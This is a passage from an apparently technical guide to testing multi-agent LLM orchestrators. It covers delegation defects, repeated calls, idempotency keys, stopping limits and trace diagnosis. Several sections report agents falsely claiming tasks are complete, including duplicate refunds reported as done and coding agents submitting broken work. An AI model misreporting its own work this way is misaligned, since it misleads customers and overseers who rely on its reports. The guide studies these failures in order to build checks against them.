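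| Defect | Meaning | Telecom example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise injection | The orchestrator presents an unsupported claim that affects the answer as a fact | "The fault is in the customer's router. Reset it." |
| Verification defect | The instructions steer a checker towards one answer or stop it from correcting a mistake | "Confirm that the refund was right." |
| Information-flow defect | A later specialist gets missing, wrong or invented input in place of an earlier result | Scheduling receives "no parts needed", written before the line test |

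In *DynaFlow*, the judge must quote the words that show each defect, and the researchers check that those words appear in the program. This check takes little effort, guards against invented defects, and can be used with any rubric. It can't catch cases where the judge quotes accurately but misinterprets the words, and the paper doesn't report how often people agreed with the judge.

All 2,257 screened examples had led to correct final answers, but only 712 passed. Even allowing for a strict judge, a correct answer is weak evidence that the instructions behind it were sound. Training on the 712 raised accuracy with compulsory delegation from 85.5% to 88.1%. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself. A control trained on 712 random examples would have shown whether it did.

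Rewording a specialist's answer for the user can also damage the information in it. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, Fu-Hinthorn ran GPT-4o on 100 retail tasks from a modified τ-bench, adding tools and instructions from up to six unrelated domains as distractions. The orchestrator did slightly worse than a "swarm", in which specialists hand the conversation to one another and reply to the user directly. Fu-Hinthorn attributes the difference to "translation", because the orchestrator had to restate each specialist's answer in its own words. A single agent did slightly better than both with one distracting domain, but its score fell sharply with two or more.

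An earlier version of the orchestrator had done much worse. Three changes raised its score by nearly 50%:

- The orchestrator got a tool that forwards a specialist's answer unchanged.
- Specialists no longer saw the messages about routing.
- The developers tried different names for the delegation tool.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of forwarding. Each task also needed only one specialist, so the comparison didn't test forwarding against combining several answers. LangChain, which published the comparison, sells orchestration software and offers these changes in its own package.

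A tester can measure this kind of loss without changing the system by scoring the specialist's final message and the reply to the user against the same expected facts. If technical support reports a fault in the outside cable and the customer reads that the house needs rewiring, the orchestrator introduced the error.

### Several subtasks in one message

Stojanovska and colleagues told their orchestrators to send each specialist a single subtask. To find bundles, they counted how many items from the user's list appeared in each message or, for the single agent, in each search query.

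| Model | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Bundling was rare, and delegation made it rarer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B. But these figures are shares of calls, and one bundled call affects several subtasks. If all of gpt-oss-120b's bundles under optional delegation had contained five items, they would have accounted for 19% of the items it delegated. A tester should report bundling as a share of both calls and delegated items.

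One specialist in the experiment received five book titles in a single message but was limited to two searches, so it couldn't look up each title separately. Bundling does less harm when a specialist has enough time and tool calls to handle everything in the message, or when one lookup answers several questions.

Counting names works for a list of books but not for most customer requests. In the telecom example, the correct message to scheduling mentions the broken cable, which technical support handles, but asks only for a new appointment. The tester should count how many of the reference plan's subtasks the message asks the specialist to do. Steps that depend on each other, such as checking for a duplicate and then refunding it, can count as one subtask.

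A tester can check whether bundling caused a failure by replaying the bundled questions as separate messages to fresh specialists. If the original specialist answered four of five questions and the fresh specialists answer all five, bundling is the likely cause. A simpler check, which can run on every trace, is to compare the number of answers in the specialist's report with the number of questions.

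### Difficulties that specialists don't report

When a website refused to show a page, single agents still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. When a page opened but contained no readable text, the figures were 60%, 50% and 45%, respectively.

Delegated systems were less accurate anyway, so lost error reports don't explain all of this gap. But the gap after a refused page is about 20 points, roughly twice the overall gap on recent facts. A likely reason is that the single agent receives the refusal directly and tries another source, while an orchestrator receives that information only if the specialist reports it. The affected items may also have differed between set-ups, since delegated systems were refused on 17% to 20% of attempts to open a page, compared with 13% for the single agent.

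### Three kinds of repetition

Repeated calls are easiest to find if the tester looks for three patterns separately.

| Pattern | Telecom example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical call | The orchestrator sends billing the same message twice | Ignore capitals and spacing, then compare the text |
| Same meaning in new words | "Refund the duplicate £42" becomes "Return the extra March payment" | Measure shared words, then use a model judge |
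| Same subtask delegated again | Billing reports the refund, and the orchestrator asks for a review of the March charges "in case one is a duplicate" | Match both calls to one subtask in the reference plan |

A match isn't necessarily a fault, so the tester has to check what happened between the two calls for a reason to ask again. The customer may have supplied a missing date, the specialist may have reported an error, or the underlying facts may have changed. The plan may also call for an independent second opinion. The production system that Shaikh and colleagues studied detects changes to a file by recording a fingerprint of its contents each time an agent reads it. Reading the file again counts as progress only if the contents have changed.

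Successful runs often contain identical repeated calls. In an example from *ClawTrace* (2026), a tool for analysing traces, GPT-5.4 read the same spreadsheet twice during a successful run, and the second read accounted for $0.018 of the run's $0.068 total cost. Error counts will not find these repeats either. Shaikh and colleagues describe a loop of 54 identical calls that all returned success.

For near-identical calls, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, use a rule based on Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in two texts, then:

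$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity of two texts is the number of different words they share, divided by the number of different words in both together. A call is a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier one, their inputs have a similarity of at least 0.8, and its result has a similarity of at least 0.9 to an earlier result. Word order makes no difference, so when gpt-oss-120b searched for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then "2025 real GDP growth Turkey" in the delegation experiment, the two searches had a similarity of 1.

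Ye and colleagues compared this rule with a model judge on 7,964 tool calls by single agents. The rule flagged 1,307 calls, and the judge classified 96.9% of those as blind retries, so the rule rarely raises a false alarm by the judge's standard. The comparison does not show how many reworded repeats the rule misses.

The rule is riskier for delegation messages, which can be long and differ in a single important detail. For example, one message might be "Refund the duplicate £42 charge of 3 March on account 20718 and report the reference". Changing the account to 20719 leaves 13 shared words out of 15, a similarity of 0.87, although the message now concerns another customer. The two results will also look much alike. A program should compare account numbers, dates and amounts exactly before it measures the similarity of the remaining text.

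### Checking the judge on reworded repeats

"Refund the duplicate £42" and "Return the extra March payment" share only the word "the", so recognising them as the same request takes a person or a model judge. Stojanovska and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to compare consecutive web searches about the same item. Two searches counted as the same only if they differed at most in word order, formatting and synonyms. Of 5,577 pairs, 9% met this definition. The rate was 7% for single agents and 11% for specialists under delegation, and most of the difference came from GPT-5, whose rate rose from 8% to 19%.

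These are searches a specialist made within one call, not repeated delegation messages, but the same kind of judge can compare messages. The definition is strict, so it misses some wasteful searches. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for the release year of "Desertion", then searched again with "book film movie" and four possible years added. The second search counts as different, even though it was hardly better targeted.

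Three of the researchers labelled 104 pairs by hand to check the judge. On the 102 pairs that the judge had also labelled, it matched the majority of the human labels 97% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because repeats are rare and a judge that always answered "different" would also be right most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

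Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa against the majority was 0.65, at the low end of the 0.65 to 0.90 range among the human labellers.

These figures imply that people marked only three to six of the 102 pairs as repeats and that the judge agreed on three. That is far too few to estimate how many repeats the judge misses. The sample also came only from book searches by gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out Qwen3-30B, which repeated itself most. A tester should add likely repeats to the sample until people have labelled at least 50 pairs as repeats, then report separately how many of those the judge found and how many of its alarms were false.

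Matching requests by meaning also takes time. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares it with exact matching as a way to stop redundant calls during a run. Matching by meaning cut tool calls from 1.56 to 1.40 per question without hurting the answers, but runs took 18% longer. The calls that the study counted as redundant fell only from 0.44 to 0.43, so most of the calls saved were probably not ones it counted as redundant. The delay doesn't matter to a tester who checks traces after the run has finished.

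### Asking again after a correct answer

An orchestrator can respond to a doubtful answer by questioning it or by delegating the subtask again. Stojanovska and colleagues measured both, for all answers and for correct ones:

| Orchestrator's response | All answers, before / after cutoff | Correct answers, before / after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or rejects the answer | 2.6% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.2% |
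| Delegates the subtask again | 6.6% / 8.6% | 6.4% / 8.8% |

The orchestrators rarely questioned a correct answer explicitly, though one gpt-oss-120b orchestrator rejected 2016, the correct year for *A Gathering of Shadows*, on the grounds that the book came out in 2022. Their repeated calls did not target wrong answers, since they delegated a subtask again about as often when the answer was right as they did overall. GPT-5 accounted for much of this repetition, repeating up to 54% of its subtasks on older growth figures.

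A second call can be justified, since the orchestrators had no access to the evidence behind an answer and a second opinion on a disputed fact can be worthwhile. In this experiment, a second call was also the only way to get more searches. A tester can check whether second calls help by scoring the answer after the first call and again after the second. If accuracy doesn't rise, the extra calls are wasted.

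The orchestrator can also go back to the specialist that did the work. In MS-Eval, Ding and colleagues prompt the orchestrator to prefer resuming a specialist that already has the relevant context. That specialist can say which sources it used, whereas a new one has to start over. A prompt in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* forbids redoing delegated tasks.

Going by the two instructions that Stojanovska and colleagues tried, simple rules like that may not achieve much. First they told agents not to repeat a search in different words. On book requests, the share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen3-30B and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Then they told specialists to report any page they couldn't open:

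| Model and set-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The scores come from only 30 requests about economic growth. Three of the four new scores lie within the original 95% confidence intervals, so chance could explain much of the change in both directions. GPT-5's improved scores are still far below the 0.89 it scored as a single agent. Sending the orchestrator the specialist's full trace would preserve every error message, but it would also fill the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation was supposed to keep out.

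### When a repeated call changes something

A repeated search wastes money and time. It can also be a symptom of a run in trouble: among the wasteful runs that Ye and colleagues examined, 68.1% of those with repeated calls ended in a wrong answer, compared with 42.2% of those with calls that found nothing new. (Many runs were in both groups, and hard questions may cause both the repetition and the errors.)

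Repeating a call is more serious when it has side effects, meaning lasting changes outside the conversation, such as a refund or a cancelled appointment. An error report from the specialist isn't a good enough reason to retry such a call, because the action may have gone through before the error. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry only if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later, or if the receiving system guarantees that repeating the request will do no harm.

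That guarantee usually depends on an *idempotency key*, a unique string that travels with the request. The receiving system performs the action at most once for each key. Suppose billing requests a £42 refund, gets no reply, and finds no refund in the ledger. Three different histories fit what it sees:

| What happened to the request | Retry with the same key | Retry with a new key | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
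| It failed | One refund | One refund | No refund |
| It is still in progress | One refund | Two refunds | One refund |
| It succeeded, but the ledger is out of date | One refund | Two refunds | One refund |

Only the retry with the same key gives one refund in every row. A retry with a new key works if the original request failed, but Liu and colleagues still count it as a fault because the agent couldn't have known that the request had failed. Testers should also count it as a fault, or they will reward agents for lucky guesses.

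Checking the records before a retry helps when the first request has finished, but it can miss a request that is still in progress. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models as single agents with simulated billing, email and other services. When the action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found the action in the records and stopped, and only 0.5% of runs ended with a duplicate. When the first request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, so these models often tried again, and 56% of runs ended with a duplicate.

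Waiting longer before the check helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. For any fixed wait, a slower request can arrive after the agent has checked and retried. In one test with delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour still created duplicates in 16% of runs.

Keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across four models, with no other change. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicates, so a tester has to count the records to detect duplicates.

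### One key for each intended action

The duplicate refund in the telecom example happened because a second billing agent made a new request, not because of a network failure. Ordinary retry protection may not cover this case. Software from the payments company Stripe can generate keys and retry requests automatically, according to the company's guide *Advanced error handling*. Each key protects one call against network failures, but the second agent's request is a new call and would normally get a new key.

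The ingredients of the key matter for the same reason. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes this recipe:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent ID},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time bucket})$$

One way to detect a repeated request is to hash the agent's ID, the request's content (the payload) and the time rounded to some interval (the time bucket). The hash is a short string that serves as the request's key. Identical inputs give the same key, so this method suits an agent that repeats its own call within that interval. If a second billing agent requested the same refund, its different ID would produce a different key and the refund would go through again. Removing the ID isn't enough if the payload includes a sentence explaining the refund, since the second agent may word that differently.

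The key should instead belong to the intended action, whichever agent carries it out. With a payment service like Stripe's, it could work as follows:

1. The orchestrator creates the subtask of refunding the duplicate March charge, and ordinary software outside the model stores a random key with it.
2. The first billing agent requests the refund. The software attaches the stored key, and the payment service refunds £42 and saves its response.
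3. The orchestrator calls billing again, and the second agent requests the refund. The software recognises the subtask and attaches the same key.
4. The payment service recognises the key and returns the saved response without paying again.

Having software attach the key is safer than leaving it to the model. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt showed no other key. When the prompt also contained an invalid "candidate recovery key", it used the correct one in only 10 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the correct key every time.

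Stripe's reference page *Idempotent requests* describes another useful check, in which the service compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ. The customer has two charges of £42, and the second agent might pick the other one as the duplicate. A key made from the charge number would then be different and let that refund through, whereas a key made for the subtask would stay the same and trigger the error.

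Stripe also advises against putting personal identifiers in keys, so a random string is a better choice than the account number. In the older version of its API, Stripe can delete keys after 24 hours, and it then treats a request that reuses one as new. A company whose orchestrator might return to a complaint the next day needs to keep its own record of completed refunds for longer than 24 hours.

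Step 3 is the weak point. If the orchestrator describes the refund as a new subtask, the software may give it a new key, so the stored record needs something stable to match on, such as the complaint's reference number. To check this, the tester lets the first refund succeed, has the orchestrator delegate it again in different words to a fresh billing agent, and confirms that the ledger shows one refund. A second test should use a customer who is owed two separate refunds of £42, because a system that blocks every similar-looking request would pass the first test but fail to pay this customer's second refund.

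## Testing when the orchestrator stops

An orchestrator can stop too early, leaving part of the request undone, or too late, after the work is finished or further calls have stopped helping. For example, an orchestrator that requests a second refund has failed to detect that the work was done, even if an idempotency key blocks the duplicate. A tester has to measure both early and late stopping, as with over-delegation and under-delegation.

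### How a run ends

| Ending | What triggers it | How it can go wrong for the telecom customer |
|---|---|---|
| Finish call | The orchestrator calls a tool that signals completion | It calls the tool before scheduling has answered |
| Plain reply | The orchestrator writes text and calls nothing | It writes "I'll now ask scheduling to move your visit" but makes no call |
| Limit | The run uses up its turns, time or money | The limit falls after the visit has moved but before the reply |
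| Repetition guard | Software outside the model sees the same call several times | The guard ends a run that was checking every few minutes whether the line had settled |

The second ending is easy to trigger by accident. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a final output as text of the expected type with no tool calls. If an orchestrator outputs a description of its next step without making the tool call, the run ends and the customer receives that description as the reply. Testers can find many of these cases by searching final replies for phrases such as "I'll now". Developers can also require a structured reply with a status for each subtask. A plain sentence doesn't fit that structure, so it should cause a visible error.

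Default turn limits differ between frameworks. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* gives a default limit of 10 turns, after which the software raises an error. A turn is one model response, including any tool calls. Anthropic's software has no default turn limit. According to Anthropic's *agent loop* guide, a run continues until the model finishes on its own unless the developer caps turns or spending. A run that reaches the turn cap ends with an error label and no final reply.

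Anthropic counts the final reply as a turn, so the correct telecom run takes three turns: one for billing and technical support in parallel, one for scheduling and one for the reply. With a limit of two, the customer gets the refund and the new appointment but no message about either. An orchestrator that makes the same calls one at a time needs four turns. A turn limit doesn't cap the number of calls, since one turn can contain several.

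LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents as a graph of steps, raises an error when a run reaches its step limit. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the cause is often an endless loop, but a complex graph can also reach the default limit naturally. A tester therefore can't tell from the error alone whether the run was stuck or just long.

OpenAI's Python software lets the developer replace the limit error with a prepared reply, such as a request to narrow the question. A test that counts errors will then miss runs that reach the limit, so the software should log them separately. A prepared reply can also mislead the customer. If it says only "We couldn't finish your request" after billing has already refunded £42, the customer may ask again and start a second refund.

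If a run pauses because a refund needs a manager's approval, OpenAI advises resuming the same run afterwards instead of starting a new turn. Testers should label such runs as paused rather than ended and check that they continue from the saved state.

### Measuring early and late stopping

Suppose the remote fix fails, so the telecom request has three required subtasks. Six runs might end like this:

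| Run | What happens | Finished at the stop | Claims everything is done | Calls after completion | Ended by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three correct calls, then the reply | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0 | No |
| 2 | No call to scheduling, but the reply promises a Friday visit | 2 of 3 | Yes | None possible | No |
| 3 | Scheduling is unavailable, and the reply warns that the visit is still on Wednesday | 2 of 3 | No | None possible | No |
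| 4 | Three correct calls, then billing and scheduling each repeat their checks | 3 of 3 | Yes | 2 | No |
| 5 | The orchestrator keeps asking for another line test and never calls scheduling | 2 of 3 | No reply | None possible | Yes |
| 6 | Three correct calls, then three more requests for confirmation | 3 of 3 | No reply | 3 | Yes |

Four measures summarise these runs:

- **Share of required subtasks finished at the stop.** The average is 5/6, or 83%.
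- **False completion claims.** Three runs claim that everything is done, and one of the claims is false, so the rate is 1/3.
- **Calls after completion.** The three runs that finished all the work made five further calls, an average of 1.7.
- **Runs ended by a limit.** The share is 2/6, or 33%.

Dividing the number of false claims by the number of runs that claim completion shows how far a customer can trust the claim. Only one run in six contains a false claim, but an orchestrator that often hits the limit makes few claims of any kind, so the share of all runs with a false claim can be low even if many of its claims are false.

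Runs 2 and 3 finish the same share of the work, but the consequences are very different. The customer in run 3 can phone to change the visit, while the customer in run 2 will be out when the engineer comes on Wednesday. Run 5 has the worst loop but adds nothing to the count of calls after completion, because it never completes the work. It appears only in the count of runs ended by a limit, which a tester should split into finished and unfinished runs.

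The reference plan also has to define "finished". A line reset is unfinished until the monitoring ends, even if a tester finds the line working an hour later. A refund may count as finished once the payment service accepts it, even if the ledger takes a day to update. If the company wants a final check of the records before each reply, the plan should include it so that it doesn't count as a late call.

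### What a lower limit changes

A lower turn limit stops loops sooner but also cuts off slow runs that would have succeeded. Suppose 100 telecom runs include 60 that need three turns, 25 that need four, and 10 that need six because billing times out and the orchestrator checks the ledger before retrying. The other five loop forever.

| Turn limit | Runs that finish | Good runs cut short | Turns spent on loops |
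|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 | 35 | 15 |

Lowering the turn limit from 10 to 5 saves 25 turns on loops but cuts short 10 good runs that handled a timeout carefully. Some of these runs stop after a refund but before the new appointment is booked. If the developer tells the orchestrator how many turns remain, it may also rush its reply to beat the limit, and some of these runs would then end with a false claim instead of being cut off.

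The same problem can distort comparisons between systems. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms that move objects around a table, includes a task in which a real arm makes five placements. PSP-Agent could take up to 1,700 control steps and succeeded in 3 of 12 attempts. Two other systems could take only 950 steps; one succeeded once and the other never did. In each of its successes, PSP-Agent placed the fourth object after step 1,200, so it would have had no successes with a 950-step limit.

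More time doesn't always help much, though. In simulation, one of *LADDER*'s systems had completed 42.1% of all placements halfway through its time budget and 49.5% by the end. A tester can plot completion over time for an orchestrator by running it with a very high limit and recording when each required subtask finishes. If the curve is still rising at the proposed limit, that limit will stop runs too early. If the curve flattens long before the limit, a lower one will mostly save money. A guard that detects repeated calls can then stop short loops sooner, provided it allows a repeat when something has changed between the calls.

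### A procedure split into steps

A system can also stop early because it chooses the wrong branch of a procedure. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of guiding a customer conversation, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, a LangGraph program divided the procedure into steps, called nodes, and added the current node's instructions to the model's prompt. At each decision point, another model call chose the next node. In the second, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt and kept track of its own place.

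Claude Sonnet also played the customer, and a model judge scored from 1 to 5 how fully each conversation completed the procedure. The researchers counted scores of 3 or lower as failures. Each percentage below is based on 200 conversations.

| Procedure | Nodes | Failures, node by node | Failures, whole procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24.0% | 11.5% |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
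| Insurance claims | 55 | 17.0% | 5.0% |

The researchers read failed travel conversations from the node-by-node system and found that some jumped to an ending before meeting the customer's needs, while others looped between gathering details and assessing them. They don't report how many did each. Their rubric could give a rough count, because it assigns a 3 to a conversation that fizzled out and a 2 to one that stalled, for example in a loop. A tester who uses the rubric should report the two scores separately.

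A single wrong choice can end the conversation early, because one branch at a decision point may lead to a polite goodbye meant for customers who have given up.

The published examples are less convincing about the cause. In the travel example, the researchers blame the node structure for losing the fact that a €2,600 budget was per person, but the simulated customer had just called it the total for four people. In the Zoom example, both systems suggested checking the browser's microphone permission. One simulated customer found that it was off and solved the problem, while the other replied that it was already on, so the two systems faced different faults. Such differences should mostly cancel out over 200 conversations, so they cast more doubt on the explanation than on the failure rates. A second judge, GPT-4.1, also scored the whole-procedure version higher for task success in all three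 domains, by 0.17 to 0.27 points.

The study's system has no specialists, tools or delegation messages, and one model writes every reply, so it doesn't test orchestration in general. The telecom orchestrator has the whole request in its context and chooses its next call freely, which makes it more like the version that did better. Dennis and colleagues expect similar failures in any system that adds instructions node by node, but they tested one framework with one graph per procedure. They acknowledge that orchestration may help with tools, several models or weaker models. A third condition, in which every node also received the whole procedure, would have shown whether the narrow instructions or the extra routing decisions caused the failures.

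The lesson for the telecom company is to put the whole complaints procedure, including the conditions for ending a run, in the orchestrator's prompt. In the study, the longer prompt made each conversation 1.3 to 1.4 times as expensive.

### Checking each subtask before moving on

*LADDER* cleanly measures early stopping because its simulator records whether each object has reached its destination. Most of its systems split an instruction such as "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate" into subgoals, one per placement. In some of them, the orchestrator passes the subgoals one at a time to a learned controller that moves the arm. The controller doesn't signal when it has finished, so the orchestrator has to decide when to move on.

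One version of the orchestrator moved on to the next subgoal whenever the gripper opened after holding something. Another used the same trigger but first checked the camera image with a vision model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and retried the subgoal if it seemed unfinished.

| Result in simulation | No verification | Verification by a vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals lost because the orchestrator moved on too early | 32.6% | 3.4% |
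| Subgoals the plan never reached | 5.7% | 21.8% |
| Tasks completed | 21.7% | 25.0% |

Verification removed most of the early stopping, but the robot completed only about three more tasks in every hundred. It used up its time retrying placements that the controller couldn't manage and never reached later ones. Even with perfect information from the simulator about both the plan and each subgoal, the same controller completed only 29.6% of tasks. Similarly, a completion check at the telecom company can detect that technical support failed to fix the line, but it doesn't improve their ability to fix it.

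PSP-Agent, which uses programmed movements instead of the learned controller, lost 16.2% of its subgoals by wrongly marking them as complete. This figure can't serve as a baseline for the 3.4%, because the two systems move the arm differently. PSP-Agent checks its own work using depth measurements. One of its checks is whether a grasped object has left its starting position, which can be true of an object that never reaches the plate. A telecom check that confirms only that the orchestrator called scheduling would have the same weakness.

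The vision model also marked some unfinished subgoals as complete and missed some that were complete. Across 23,145 checks, 88.6% of its "complete" verdicts were correct, but it recognised only 61.8% of the completed subgoals. Each missed completion can make the robot repeat finished work.

Counting finished subgoals misses failures in which every subgoal is completed but the task's rules are broken. This happened in 32.3% of the robot's failed attempts at tasks with a required order. A telecom run can likewise finish all three subtasks in the wrong order if the engineer's visit comes before technical support has tried the remote fix.

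### Coding agents that report wrong work as complete

An agent's judgment that it has finished is unreliable when it can check its work only with its own tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, built 280 chains of 20 programming requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request goes to an agent in a fresh conversation, working on the code that the previous request left behind. The agent calls a submit tool when it believes it has finished. Hidden tests then grade the code, but the agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the code passed.

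The ten models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked as single agents without an orchestrator. They were still in a similar position to a specialist that starts with a fresh context and has to build on earlier work reported as complete.

On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of whole chains. Much of this drop follows from the length of the chains. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would complete 20 independent requests without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). In the experiment, 39% of attempts completed a whole chain without missing a request or breaking earlier work. The 51% also includes chains in which the agent had repaired its mistakes by the end.

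Comparing agents on identical requests gives better evidence of harm. Agents failed a request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it followed an unnoticed mistake than when they started from the developers' correct code. They had usually submitted the faulty work after it passed tests they wrote themselves, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

Asking another model to review the work didn't solve the problem. The ten models each reviewed 1,090 pairs of implementations, with one correct and one wrong in each pair, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time on average. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. An orchestrator that asks a second model whether the work is finished may therefore gain very little unless that model has evidence the first one lacked.

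An external verdict raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. After each failed request, the researchers sent the agent one message that verification had failed and let it try one repair. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain and raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which something that had worked stopped working.

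Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of a bare "verification failed". For an orchestrator, "The visit is still booked for Wednesday" should therefore be more useful than "The request is incomplete". Cuadron and Gupta also recommend sending the verdict directly to the specialist that did the work, though they didn't test a system with specialists.

### What a completion check has to inspect

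A completion check needs evidence other than the orchestrator's statement that it has finished, because that statement is what the check is testing. Each source of evidence is incomplete, so the check has to combine sources that cover each other's gaps.

| Evidence | Question for the telecom run | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages | Does every part of the request have a result, including the conditional visit? | A result that is false |
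| Specialists' reports | Did scheduling confirm a new time? | A report of a change that never happened |
| Company records | Is there one refund, and is the visit on Friday? | Work that leaves no record, or a change still in progress |
| Running work | Is any specialist, reset or payment still active? | Work that nobody started |
| The order of calls | Did technical support report before the visit moved? | A correct sequence of failed calls |
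| The reply | Does every promise match a record or report? | A part of the request that the reply doesn't mention |

The list of required subtasks is the hardest part to get right in a live system. In a test, it comes from the reference plan. In production, the simplest source is the orchestrator's own plan, but if that plan leaves out the visit, the check will pass even though the visit is missing. A separate step should extract the list from the customer's messages instead, and the company should test that step on requests with conditions and several parts.

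The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Cuadron and Gupta also rejected correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two points, because agents nearly always left the correct code working. False alarms about refunds are more dangerous. If a check missed completed refunds as often as *LADDER*'s vision model missed completed subgoals, it would miss about 38 in every 100. An orchestrator that called billing again each time could issue about 38 duplicate refunds, unless each retry carried the original key.

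A tester can measure the check's errors by applying it at different stages of a correct run. In the telecom case, the check should return "unfinished" before any calls, after billing, and after technical support reports that the remote fix failed. It should return "finished" once the visit has been moved. The tester then changes one fact at a time. If scheduling reports success but the appointment book still shows Wednesday, the run should fail the check. If the payment service has accepted the refund but the ledger doesn't show it yet, the run should pass without another call to billing.

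## Reading failed runs: naming the failure and finding the step that caused it

A completion check can show that the engineer's visit is still on Wednesday, but not why. The orchestrator may never have called scheduling, may have sent it the wrong account number, or may have accepted a false confirmation. Each cause needs a different fix, so someone has to read the trace, name the failure and find the step where it began.

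### What the trace must record

Many logs keep only what each agent wrote. To diagnose a failure, a tester also needs to know what information and options the orchestrator had at each decision.

| Record | Question it answers in the telecom run |
|---|---|
| The specialists available at each step, with their descriptions and tools | Could the orchestrator have called scheduling at that point? |
| The full text in the orchestrator's context at that step | Had technical support's report arrived yet? |
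| The exact delegation message | Did it mention the cable? |
| The specialist's tool calls, errors and final message | Did scheduling change the appointment, or only report that it had? |
| The reason the run stopped | Did the orchestrator finish, or did a turn limit cut it off? |
| The versions of the prompts, models and software | Did anything change since the last run that worked? |

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such records help. Their TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Magentic-One has an orchestrator and a fixed team of specialists, Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components. Experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. GPT-4o, now an old model, then tried to identify both,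 using tools to look up individual steps.

| What the trace contained | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task or system | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Only what each agent wrote | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% improvement in step accuracy, which is a relative gain equal to 13 percentage points. Most of that gain depends on the agents' inputs. If the orchestrator calls scheduling without mentioning the cable, a log of outputs can't show whether it ignored technical support's report or never received it. The first is a fault in the model's decision, and the second is probably a fault in the software that builds its context.

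To collect the inputs, the researchers routed all traffic between the agents and the model through a small program that saved every request and response. This required no changes to the agents and recorded the text the model actually received.

Full traces also contain customers' data. A telecom company could mask card numbers before storing a trace, but it should replace each number with the same placeholder every time, so that a tester can still see when a card number from billing appeared in a message to technical support.

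### Getting two people to agree on labels

Two people who read the same trace may name different failures. A labelling procedure for a set of failed runs could go like this:

1. Write a definition of each failure, with one example that counts and one that doesn't. Allow several labels per run, because an orchestrator can leak a card number and also stop too early.
2. Have two people label the same 40 runs separately. For each label, they note the step that shows the failure and whether they are sure.
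3. Calculate their agreement for each label.
4. Discuss the disagreements, rewrite the definitions and try again on new runs. People who have just discussed a run will agree about it whether or not the definition has improved.
5. Once agreement is good, divide the remaining runs between them, keep some overlap, and settle the uncertain cases together.

Cohen's kappa works for two human annotators just as it does for checking a model judge. Suppose Ana gives the label "missing context" to 8 of the 40 runs and Ben gives it to 10. They agree on 6 runs that have it and 28 that don't, so they agree on 34 of 40, or 85%. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would both say yes in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of runs and both say no in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and

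$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.57$$

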